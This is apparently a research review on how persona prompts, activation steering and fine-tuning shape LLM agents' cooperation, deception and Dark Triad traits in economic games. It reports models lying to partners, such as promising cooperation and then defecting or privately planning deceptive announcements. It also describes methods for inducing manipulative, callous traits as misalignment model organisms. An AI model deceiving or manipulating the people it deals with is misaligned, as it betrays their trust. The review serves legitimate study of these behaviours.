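Cunning and competitive sellers won most often, and at the highest prices, against altruistic and cooperative buyers. Prices fell sharply when the roles were reversed. Some of this was exploitation in the strict sense. Sellers running on Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 262 of their 294 rounds, and the reported averages imply a mean price of less than 39 in those rounds, below the item's cost. The paper does not break these losses down by the buyer's persona, so it is unclear whether cunning buyers caused them.

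The study does not report a separate deal rate. It counts failed talks as draws, along with sales at exactly 50, and the average price of all draws is exactly 50. Any failed talks therefore seem to have entered the averages as fair sales, which would make a persona that scared partners off look better than it was. The distortion cannot be large, because draws made up only 5.5% of rounds. Cunning agents had fewer draws than the control, so they cannot have lost many deals, unlike the cunning player that divided $100 in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment. In this study, cunning meant exaggeration and misleading claims, which a partner may never notice, whereas Bianchi and colleagues' character openly insulted its partner.

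Every round was a single encounter, so a cunning agent never suffered from the kind of bad reputation that prompt injection led to in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition.

### A malicious player among three

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) studied how a malicious player affects the others. Three agents running on the same model played five rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a related game, either Chicken or Stag Hunt. Before each round, each agent sent one short message, then chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two separately. The system prompt made all three competitive, and the default player's prompt added nothing else. The benevolent player also valued honesty and other people's well-being, while the malicious player cared only about winning and was free to lie.

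The malicious player won between 44% and 87% of games, depending on the model, and the default player won between 6% and 41%. The paper gives these rates only for games in which the researchers were also trying to protect the default player, so there is no baseline to compare them with.

Winning here means having the highest score, which makes betrayal attractive. In the basic Prisoner's Dilemma, each pair of players has the same payoffs as in Sakai and colleagues' games (5, 3, 1 and 0). A player who cooperates for four rounds and then defects against both others finishes with 34 points to their 27. Defecting from the start is riskier. If the other two defect against the defector from round two but keep cooperating with each other, they finish with 19 points each and the defector with 18. The malicious player won 87% of games on Llama 3.3 70B, so either the others rarely responded this way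 or the betrayals came late, but it isn't possible to tell which from the win rates.

A player that lies can outscore the others in a round and still earn fewer points than it would have by keeping its word. In a sample Stag Hunt, a gpt-oss-120b player promised to hunt the stag with the other two players and then hunted a hare. It earned 6 points and the others earned 4 each. If it had kept its promise, all three would have earned 8.

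To measure contagion, Chang and colleagues gave the default player yes-or-no statements about 12 traits before and after the game. Its score on a trait is the share of answers that fit the trait. The table shows how its Machiavellianism score changed, in percentage points. In the first column, all three players had the default persona. In the second, the default player played with one malicious and one benevolent player. The last two columns show mixed groups like this in which the researchers tried two ways to protect the default player.

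| Model | Three default players | Mixed group | Mixed, prompt repeated | Mixed, own traits restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |

The malicious player made a large difference to the default player on Llama, a smaller one on DeepSeek and almost none on the other two models. Agreeableness followed the same pattern. On Llama it fell by 32 points in mixed groups and by 17 in groups of three default players, so part of the drift came from playing a competitive game at all. The mixed groups also contained a benevolent player, whose influence may have hidden some of the malicious player's. The drift would presumably not carry over to a new conversation, because the default player answered the statements with the whole game still in its context and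 its weights did not change.

The first attempted remedy was to repeat the default player's system prompt before each of its turns, which usually made things worse. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that a model's kinder tendencies are implicit and not stated in the prompt. The prompt does state that the player is competitive, so repeating it may have made the player more competitive.

Their own remedy is to remind the model of the default player's implicit tendencies. They find the traits on which the default player agrees with more than 85% of the statements, which are nearly always kind or cooperative traits. Before each turn, they add a sentence saying that the player adheres to one or more of these statements. This worked better than repeating the prompt in 33 of 40 comparisons and removed most of the drift, although the default player on Llama still ended up 20 points more willing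 to say that the ends justify the means.

However, the reminders come from the same collection of statements as the test, so a player that has just read that it believes in treating people kindly will probably agree with similar statements a moment later. The remedy improved what the default player said about itself much more than it protected that player in the games. Compared with repeating the prompt, it lowered the malicious player's win rate from 55% to 44% on DeepSeek and from 72% to 65% on Qwen, left it at about 86% on Llama and raised it from 68% to 79% on gpt-oss.

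### Turning up dark traits inside a model

Psychologists group three socially aversive traits as the Dark Triad: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsive antisocial behaviour). In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) increased these traits in Llama 3.3 70B by activation steering, without a persona in the prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each with a rough label. They had the model respond to 140 questionnaire items, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one, and selected the three features that differed most between the two roles. The labels of these features concern manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences.

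They then gave the steered model 12 short workplace and everyday scenarios and had it rate the darker choice from 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.38 to 2.15. Willingness to report a colleague's mistake for personal advantage and to take credit for a team's work both rose from 2 to 4. Ratings stayed at 1 in the two scenarios about deception, letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a defect in a car for sale. The model also became much more callous on an empathy questionnaire (1.77 to 3.73) while keeping most of its ability to read emotions (3.92 to 3.50), as people high in these traits do.

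Berg and Lulla report that dark choices rose by more than ten standard deviations. That figure is a poor measure of the rise's size, because the standard deviation comes from five repeated runs of one model, which gave nearly the same results. The model's score changed by 0.77 points, out of a possible change of 4. A Machiavellian persona in the prompt brought the score to 4.83.

The weaker of the two pieces of evidence that steering left deception unchanged is a sender-receiver game, in which the model knows the payoffs of two options and tells a trusting partner which is better. In three rounds a lie benefits the sender, and in three the truth helps the partner. The model gave the same answers in every condition, even under the prompted Machiavellian persona that chose the dark option nearly everywhere else. It also sent the same message when Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs of the two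 options, so the game cannot show that steering leaves deception unchanged.

The two deception scenarios are better evidence because their scores can change. The persona's average of 4.83 over 12 scenarios is a total of only 2 points below the maximum, so each deception scenario must have scored at least 3 under the persona. Steering left both at 1. But there are only two of them, and the line between exploitation and deception is blurry. Letting a useful misunderstanding persist counts as exploitation in the study, and steering raised its score from 2 to 3.6. In a separate set of moral dilemmas, the steered model also became willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, which most people would call deception. The safer conclusion is that steering made the model more willing to take an advantage and stay silent about it, but did not change its scores on two scenarios about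 misleading someone.

In the moral dilemmas, steering towards the dark features raised the model's endorsement of pointless harm from 20% to 48%, but steering away from them also raised it, to 40%. So some of the increase may come from steering itself, whatever the direction.

### Training on questionnaires

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, used fine-tuning instead. They trained seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on psychological questionnaires with the most extreme answers filled in. Each training set used 36 items for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism, up to 64 for psychopathy, or all of these together. The models then took two tests that no training item described, the sender-receiver game and a set of 20 moral dilemmas, and 318 people took the same tests. In half the dilemmas the harm serves little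 purpose, and in the other half it prevents something worse. The last row of the table gives the scores that random answers would produce.

| Training | Lies that pay (of 3) | Helpful truths (of 3) | Endorses pointless harm | Endorses harm for a greater good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 2.41 | 22% | 50% |
| All three traits | 1.44 | 2.31 | 44% | 72% |
| Machiavellianism | 1.43 | 2.23 | 54% | 71% |
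| Narcissism | 1.62 | 1.81 | 40% | 68% |
| Psychopathy | 1.53 | 2.02 | 50% | 71% |
| Random answers | 1.50 | 1.50 | 50% | 50% |

Lies and pointless harm both increased, to rates close to those in the random row. Lulla and colleagues say that the tuned models followed instructions less well because training had fitted them to very short answers, so some of the change may be due to confusion. Confusion cannot explain the last column, where every tuned model moved away from 50%, so the greater willingness to cause harm for a purpose is the firmest result. It also matches the study's human data, in which that willingness was the strongest positive predictor of Machiavellianism.

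The more specific parallels between the models and people are weaker. The narcissistic models lied most, and lying was also linked to narcissism in people, but the statistical model behind that link predicted people's narcissism no better than guessing the average. All four kinds of tuned model scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait the researchers had trained. The evidence that training made the models more antisocial in general is much stronger than the evidence that it gave them three distinct personalities.

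Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training has hardened models against deception in particular. If it has, a few dozen questionnaire answers were apparently enough to weaken that resistance, at least on average across the seven models.

### Refusing, softening or complying

A model given a ruthless persona can refuse to play, play a milder character, or do as the prompt asks. Older models sometimes refused, as GPT-3.5 did in some of Phelps and Russell's games.

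The two newest models that Chang and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from 2025, seem to have mostly followed instructions to play a malicious persona. On gpt-oss, the malicious player won at least 68% of games, while the default player's trait scores hardly changed. So a model can resist picking up malicious traits from an opponent and still play a malicious character well when instructed to. On DeepSeek, the malicious player won about half of its games, possibly because it was less ruthless or because its opponents played better.

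The paper does not report refusals, and its set-up could hide them. An agent that gives no valid move cooperates by default, so a refusal to betray the other player would be recorded as cooperation. The counts include all 480 games between default players but only 461 of the 480 mixed games without a remedy. Of the 19 missing games, 18 were games of Chicken. Refusals could explain the gap, but so could formatting errors.

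The latest models do not seem to avoid dishonesty, even without a persona that calls for it. In several of Shi and colleagues' games, GPT-5.2 wrote in its private plan that it would announce one move and make another, then did so, without a persona instructing it to. In the Diner's Dilemma it did this for all ten rounds. In a Public Goods Game it started almost as dishonestly, but by the ninth round it was breaking only 1% of its announcements. A ruthless persona would have little room to increase lying in the first game and a great deal in the second.

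Companies can also refuse earlier, during training. Lulla and colleagues wanted to train OpenAI's models on 64 psychopathy items, but the company's usage policies blocked 20 of them, so the researchers trained on the rest.

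## When a model claims a trait, does its play show it?

A persona prompt can change a model's answers to a questionnaire about itself, the reasons it gives for its moves, and the moves themselves, but one can change without the others. An agent told to be agreeable might describe itself as considerate and say its move is meant to rebuild trust, yet defect. Earlier results already gave reason to doubt that questionnaire answers predict play. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored almost the same on agreeableness but played differently, and the SVO angles of models without a profile shifted when researchers reversed the order of the answers. Still, a questionnaire takes far less effort to run than hundreds of games, and Vaccaro and Curhan, for example, propose one as a check that a persona has worked.

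### A persona that changed the answers but not the behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared questionnaires with behaviour in 12 models trained to follow instructions, from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model filled in a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and keep to goals. It then did four tasks that psychologists use with people:

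- Risk-taking: decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when most cards earn points but some lose them.
- Social bias: match names from two social groups with good and bad words.
- Honesty: answer factual questions, state a confidence in each answer, and state it again on review.
- Sycophancy: answer a moral dilemma, then answer it again after reading a user's opposite opinion.

For most pairs of trait and task, research on people predicts the direction of the link, such as more sycophancy from agreeable people. Only about 24% of the links in the models were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the human direction, about what chance would give. When nonsignificant links were included, the largest models matched the human direction more often, at 64% for Claude, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only the Qwen3 figure was clearly above chance.

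The researchers then gave the models an agreeable persona to test its effect on sycophancy, and a self-regulated persona to test its effect on risk-taking. They measured how well each score predicted whether the persona was in the prompt. When self-reported agreeableness was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the agreeable persona was present were about 50 times higher. For sycophancy, the odds ratio was 1.03, and it stayed between 0.95 and 1.4 across three wordings of the persona. Risk-taking did not reliably predict the self-regulated persona either.

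This is good evidence that a changed questionnaire score does not guarantee changed behaviour, but weaker evidence that personas have no effect on behaviour. The researchers chose sycophancy and risk-taking for the persona test because these had shown the most counterintuitive patterns earlier, which made a null result more likely. Neither task is a social dilemma, and an agreeable character has no obvious reason to change its mind about a moral dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, cooperation fell to zero for both GPT-4o and GPT-5 at Sakai and colleagues' lowest agreeableness setting.

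On risk, too, agents' play matches their personas better when the personas describe the tested behaviour more closely. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B personas that stated an attitude towards risk and an intention to seek or avoid it. The agents then foraged at one of nine locations, where going further out brought more reward but a higher chance of being caught by a predator. Risk-averse agents chose location 3.1 on average, neutral ones 4.5 and risk-seeking ones 7.2, and predators caught them in 15%, 27% and 58% of rounds. Okada and colleagues picked these three personas from eight because they were well separated, which partly explains the size of the gap, but risk-taking rose steadily across all eight.

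A broad trait can also affect play in a game that suits it. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) studied a method for setting a trait anywhere between its low and high ends, using the Dictator Game and traits from HEXACO, a six-trait relative of the Big Five. Gifts rose with honesty-humility but did not change with emotionality, the same pattern found in studies of people.

### How easily the answers move

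Psychologists have long known that people "fake good" on personality tests to get a job and "fake bad" to get a diagnosis or a lighter sentence. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, do the same. For each Dark Triad trait, a model read about 1,000 everyday situations and picked one of four responses, two of which fit the trait. Its score for that trait was the share of its answers that fit.

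The baseline prompt said that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. The other prompts described an assessment without telling the model how to answer. An assessment for a job at a psychological treatment centre gave the model a reason to look kind, and one for a leadership post with decisions that hurt employees gave it a reason to look ruthless. Two court evaluations did the same for legal settings.

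Most models lowered their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores when kindness would help, and most raised them when ruthlessness would help, more so for the jobs than for the court. Psychopathy scores changed less consistently, partly because many models already scored close to zero. Models also shifted towards darker answers less reliably than towards kinder ones.

When the researchers told the models to "project a ruthless strategic profile", most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points, a net change in over 700 of 1,000 answers. When told to fake severe impairment for a court, GPT-4.1 gave no usable answer to 37% to 61% of the items, probably because of its safety filters, so its large increases apply only to the items it answered.

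The explicit instruction is effectively a persona prompt, so the jump mostly shows that models follow instructions. The milder changes matter more for measurement because they came from only a description of who would read the answers. They also appeared on scenario questions, which ask what the model would do and should be harder to answer in a flattering way than "I am a kind person". A high score after a persona prompt therefore shows that the prompt affected the model's answers, but not how the model will treat a partner when points are at stake.

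### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Some of the same researchers later argued that the earlier comparison had not been a fair test of self-reports. Even in people, broad traits predict specific acts poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* therefore used questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which cover attitudes, social pressure, control and intentions for one particular act. A Big Five item asks whether the respondent is generally cautious, while one of these items asks whether they intend to flip cards carefully in this card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

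The researchers tested 11 models on the same four kinds of task. They ran each model many times, varying the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and using two opposite versions of the questionnaire, for example one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains. They then correlated self-reports with behaviour across those runs. In some runs the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, and in others the model did the task in a new one.

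| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | no clear change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

The specific questionnaire worked far better than the Big Five. Its average correlation, leaving out implicit bias, was 0.40, which is within the human range, while the Big Five's best correlations on the first three tasks were 0.06 to 0.07 in the same conversation. On implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to be unbiased gave more stereotyped answers. The paper considers this consistent with theory because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. Still, anyone using the questionnaire to choose a fair model would favor the models that gave more stereotyped answers.

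The questionnaire was also part of the prompt. A model that has just rated a policy tends to adopt it, so within the same conversation the self-report partly produces the behaviour it seems to predict. The clearest example is sycophancy. Models described themselves consistently in the two set-ups (0.59), but how often they gave in to the user in one was unrelated to how often they did in the other (−0.02). For Qwen3 235B, this relation was almost perfectly reversed.

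Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall between self-reported traits and play when the two took place in separate conversations. Giving each model 30 personas made self-reports more stable across conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. But none of the nine other models gained a reliable link, and the link weakened in the two that had one.

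A self-report predicts behaviour only under narrow conditions. It should ask about the act itself, and the behaviour should vary little between conversations. Measuring both in the same conversation raises the correlation but changes what it means. For an agent that will meet strangers in new conversations, the self-report has to predict behaviour in a separate conversation. Cooperation is probably more like sycophancy than honesty in this respect, since it depends on what the partner does. Nobody has shown this, because none of the four tasks was a cooperation game.

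*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* also reports that differences between models' self-reports correlate with differences in their behaviour, and suggests using questionnaires to choose among models. A second study from 2026, Contreras's *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found little support for that. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, so that a poor result could not be blamed on traits made for humans. The models' answers sorted into five stable dimensions, and 151 people rated samples of the same models' replies to ordinary requests.

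The average correlation between models' self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, although the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Only verbosity came close to a useful correlation, at 0.40. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. These results cover general habits, without personas or games, and come from only 25 models, so a moderate correlation on any single dimension could have been missed. The small sample is a less likely explanation for the low average, because the upper end of its 95% range is only 0.18.

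In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave personality and risk tests to 56 models and attributed the apparent profiles mostly to the tests themselves.

### How a steering vector is made

Questionnaires are not the only text that can part from play. A model also explains its moves, and activation steering can show whether explanations and moves shift together. Sun and Zhang's altruism vector, which made Qwen 2.5-7B more generous in the Dictator Game, is a good case because the procedure is simple enough to follow step by step:

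1. Sun and Zhang wrote a one-sentence description of altruistic responses: they benefit other people, often at a cost to the speaker, with no return expected.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas, about matters like donating to charity and helping coworkers. Qwen 2.5-7B answered each one under five instructions that call for altruism and five that call for self-interest, which gives 500 answers.
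3. GPT-4.1 mini rated every answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the self-interested one less than 50.
4. They fed each remaining answer back through Qwen and recorded the activations at each of its 28 layers, averaged over the whole answer. Each answer then corresponds to one long list of numbers per layer.
5. At each layer, they subtracted the self-interested list from the altruistic one in every pair and averaged the differences.

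If *P*ᵢ and *N*ᵢ are the altruistic and self-interested activations for pair *i*, and *n* pairs remain, the vector is

*x* = (1/*n*) Σ (*P*ᵢ − *N*ᵢ)

During a game, they replaced the activation *a* at layer 20 with

*a*′ = *a* + β*x*

where β is the steering coefficient.

Suppose a layer held only two numbers. If the altruistic answers average (3, 1) and the self-interested ones (1, 2), then *x* is the difference, (2, −1). With β = 1.5, adding β*x* changes an activation of (1, 2) to (4, 0.5).

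The same vector can also measure a trait without steering. Multiplying an activation by *x*, number by number, and adding the results gives its projection, a score for how far it points in the altruistic direction. In the example, the projection is 0 before steering and 7.5 after. Altruistic instructions in the prompt changed the projection, but selfish ones left it about where it was with no instruction. Either Qwen is already self-interested by default, or selfishness is not simply the reverse of altruism inside the model. The second explanation would also explain the odd results of negative steering.

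The procedure uses no game moves. The vector captures the difference between answers that GPT-4.1 mini judges altruistic and answers that it does not. Experiments showed that adding the vector also changes how much money Qwen gives away, but Qwen's words and its giving did not have to change at the same rate.

### Kinder words and smaller sums

The model's play did not always match the trait it expressed. Altruism steering sharply changed its vocabulary. In the Dictator Game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at β = −3 and almost never at β = 3, while "kind" went from never to 1.1 times. In the Apology Game, the model has cost its partner $100 and decides how much to repay. Between β = 0 and β = 5, GPT-4.1 mini's ratings of the model's altruism tripled, but the repayment rose by only half. Part of this gap may come from steering the model too strongly, since Sun and Zhang found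 that at such high settings its answers became less coherent and its stated reasons sometimes no longer matched its choice.

The clearest mismatch between the model's words and its play came from a second vector, for forgiveness, whose strength they kept between −3 and 3 for that reason. They built it in the same way, from answers that favour second chances over grudges, and tested it in eight situations where a partner had usually done something wrong. Positive steering raised the forgiveness ratings in all eight. In the Trust Game, the model has $100 and chooses how much to send to a partner. The amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. After a betrayal, the strongly steered model sent less than the unsteered one. It typically sent about $30 and called this a careful first step towards rebuilding confidence, an explanation that the rating model scored as very forgiving.

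The Trust Game is an imperfect test because sending money is also an investment. The unsteered model often mentioned the possible gain, so some of the fall may reflect a loss of interest in profit rather than a grudge. But choices also became less forgiving in a game where the model could pay $5 to take $15 from a partner who had taken more than their share. Punishing the partner earns the model nothing, so a loss of interest in profit doesn't explain that change.

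Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expects of others. They rewrote the games so that the model had to predict how much a partner would give it or whether the partner would forgive it. Steering these expectation vectors changed the predictions more than steering the model's own altruism or forgiveness did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best move for personas like the half-a-dollar one depends on what they expect their partner to do. A questionnaire about kindness would not detect a change in those expectations.

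These results all come from one small model, and none of its games lasted more than one decision, although some prompts described earlier rounds. GPT-4.1 mini also rated the text used to build the vectors, rated the results and extracted the decisions. In Contreras's study, models' self-reports of responsiveness agreed much better with other language models' ratings than with people's ratings (0.53 against 0.18). The evidence for that gap is a single, barely significant test, but it is a reason to suspect that language models share an idea of what a trait sounds like.

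### Reasons that fit the move

Without steering, models seem rarely to make moves that openly contradict their reasoning. In the Stag Hunt games of *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), models stated one choice in their reasoning and gave the opposite as their answer in 29 of 12,600 cases, or 0.2%. In the Public Goods Game of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), players whose contributions kept rising cited group welfare as their reason, while those whose contributions kept falling cited their own payoff.

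That agreement is weak evidence about causes. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) acknowledges that private reasoning may rationalise a choice instead of determining it, although it treats the consistent patterns as meaningful. Its results also show that a model's reasons can be a misleading guide to outcomes. GPT-4.1 mini's private thoughts contained almost no talk of withholding help (0.3%), but it still did badly because it was not competent enough at the task.

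A player's messages to its partner are less reliable than its private reasoning, because it can gain by misleading its partner. The agents in *From Apology to Action* (2026) exchanged apologies and promises in a repeated game. In one case, Gemini promised to cooperate and did. In another, Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated. In a third, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation. The second case looks like deceit and the third like a misunderstanding, but we could not distinguish them from the cooperation rate alone.

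### Which measure to trust

When a model's moves don't match the trait it claims, a study of cooperation or aggression should trust the moves, because the model affects its partner's payoff only through them. Training also shapes what a model says about itself more directly than how it plays. *The Personality Illusion* compared six small models before and after training to follow instructions. The trained versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less from one run to the next, which is easily mistaken for accuracy.

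Suppose a persona raises a model's agreeableness score from 4.2 to 4.8, and the model's explanations now mention trust, but it cooperates with every scripted partner as often as a control does. The persona has changed what the model says but not how it plays. If the score instead stays at 4.2 while cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner drops from 80% to 30%, the persona has changed the model's play even though its questionnaire score is the same.

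Moves can also mislead, because a model may not understand the game. A capture rate in Ludo means little if the model cannot tell which moves are captures. The model's stated reasons can reveal errors such as calling defection cooperation, but asking it directly for each move's payoff is a better check. Behaviour can also change with the conversation, as sycophancy did, so the test should use the prompt and the kind of partner that the agent will meet. Any questionnaire should be given in a separate conversation, because answering it may alter the model's play.

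Self-reports remain the right measure when the researcher wants to reproduce self-reports, for example when simulating how people answer a survey. They may also become useful for predicting behavior if they are specific enough. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) tests this with the Trust Game by having a model in character forecast its own moves against partners with clearly defined strategies, then comparing the forecast with its actual moves. A team can learn how accurate such forecasts are for its own model, persona and game by running this check, but would have to repeat it after changing any of them.

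## How much does the persona matter next to the payoffs and its wording?

Most experiments so far varied the persona but not the payoffs, and most worded each persona in only one way. A persona effect that looks large in such an experiment could be small compared with the effect of changing the payoffs, or could disappear if the persona were rewritten as a list. Several studies from 2026 also vary the payoffs or the wording.

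### Four stakeholders and a table of payoffs

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents make one choice each without seeing the others' choices. An industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, a government regulates or does not, an environmental activist campaigns or stays quiet, and a citizens' group buys green products or cheap ones. Each of the 53 scenarios has a short story and a table of what every agent earns under each of the 16 combinations of choices.

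The study measures how often the four players' choices form a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could earn more by changing only their own choice. In 41 scenarios, such as one with a heavy carbon tax, all four going green is an equilibrium and all four doing the opposite is not. In the other 12, the reverse is true. In a debt crisis, for example, polluting earns the industrialist at least 6.5 points more than clean production, whatever the other three do.

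In half of the runs, each agent had a persona of about two sentences. The industrialist's includes "You prefer profitability and flexibility, but repeated scandals could invite harsh regulation." The agents saw both the story and the payoff table in half of the runs, and only the story in the rest. The results table shows how often play reached an equilibrium for four small open models from 2023 and 2024.

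| Model | Persona, story only | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, story only | No persona, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Going green is the equilibrium** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 98% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 90% | 98% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 98% | 96% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 89% | 75% | 96% | 17% |
| **Polluting is the equilibrium** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
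| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7% | 0% | 7% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

When Qwen 32B could see the payoffs, personas cut how often it reached the polluting equilibrium from 90% to zero where the payoffs favoured polluting. Where the payoffs favoured going green, personas raised how often it reached the green equilibrium from 17% to 75%. The personas therefore seem to have pushed play towards green choices in both kinds of scenario. Llama and Mistral never reached the polluting equilibrium, even without personas, so the evidence that personas override payoffs comes from the two Qwen models.

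Even for Qwen, removing the persona also added an instruction to follow the payoffs, because the prompt without a persona told each agent that it was a player in a strategic game and should choose by the payoff information. Qwen 32B did not follow the payoffs very well even with this instruction. When they favoured the green equilibrium, it should have reached it easily but did so in only 17% of runs, which suggests that it often made the selfish-sounding choice regardless of the payoffs.

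An equilibrium rate of zero also does not mean that every agent ignored the payoffs, because an equilibrium requires all four agents to follow them. If each followed the payoffs 70% of the time, all four would do so in only 24% of runs. In one sample, a Qwen 7B industrialist with a persona chose to pollute and cited its payoffs of 15 and 14.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad also wrote seven versions of the personas for each scenario. One gave only the role's name, one replaced "Industrialist" with "Business Leader", and one turned the roles into stereotypes, such as an executive who sees regulation as a threat. Another told the agents to maximise their payoffs and use the persona only for style. The versions led to an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes per scenario, depending on the model, and as many as five in some scenarios.

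This shows that a rewritten persona can change which equilibrium the agents reach, but the effect can't be attributed to wording alone, because the stereotypes and the order to maximise payoffs change what the persona asks for. Some of the variation may also be due to chance. Manoranjan and Gaikwad found no significant difference among the four models in how much their outcomes varied, but their test cannot separate the effect of rewording from variation between runs of the same wording.

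### The same dilemma in larger and smaller numbers

The size of the payoffs can also change while the incentives stay the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* uses a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which players should keep their penalties low. Each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

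The table shows how many percentage points more often each model cooperated when its persona was "cooperative" than when it was "selfish". The last column shows how much the model's overall cooperation rate, with both personas pooled, varied across the ten factors.

| Model | Persona effect, factors 0.01 and 0.1 | Persona effect, factors 0.25 to 1,000 | Range across factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 | 8.1 |
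| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 | 63.6 |

Whether the persona or the payoffs matter more varies across the five models. Changing the size of the payoffs affected Grok more than the persona did, but Qwen responded far more to the persona. Claude's overall rate hardly changed, but only because its selfish and cooperative players moved in opposite directions. At the larger scaling factors, the persona effect for GPT-5.4 Nano was too small to distinguish from zero.

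Qwen and Grok cooperated more as selfish players at every factor. The cause is unknown, but the models may have misread the penalties as rewards. They would then see a Prisoner's Dilemma with the two options swapped. A selfish player would choose the option that the researchers count as cooperation, because it would earn 10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0, depending on the other player's choice. This mistake is easy to make with the Chinese and Arabic prompts, which list penalties and then tell the model to maximise its reward. The explanation would still have to account for why Claude and Gemini reversed only when the numbers were small.

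### A paragraph, a list and a table

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the payoffs fixed and changed only whether a persona was written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a two-column table. The persona describes a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent and stays competitive. They had two copies of the same model, with the persona in the same format, play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They ran each condition 30 times.

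In their later, fuller analysis of the same set-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. Its payoff was 1.48 points a round lower with the list. If the players had always made the same move, the drop of 75.2 percentage points in cooperation would have lowered the payoff by 1.50, so nearly all the lost cooperation became mutual defection. Both versions told the model to maximise its payoff, but it earned about half as much with the list.

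These are the largest gaps between any two of the three formats:

| Model | Cooperation, percentage points | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 1.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 1.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 0.14 |

By comparison, rewording the rules of the game moved cooperation by at most 19.3 points in any of the four models.

The formats also mattered against scripted opponents. With the same persona and a partner that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph. Defecting against that partner earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so GPT-5.2 must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph. With the list, it earned 1.46 less than with the table, which means it cooperated about 73% of the time.

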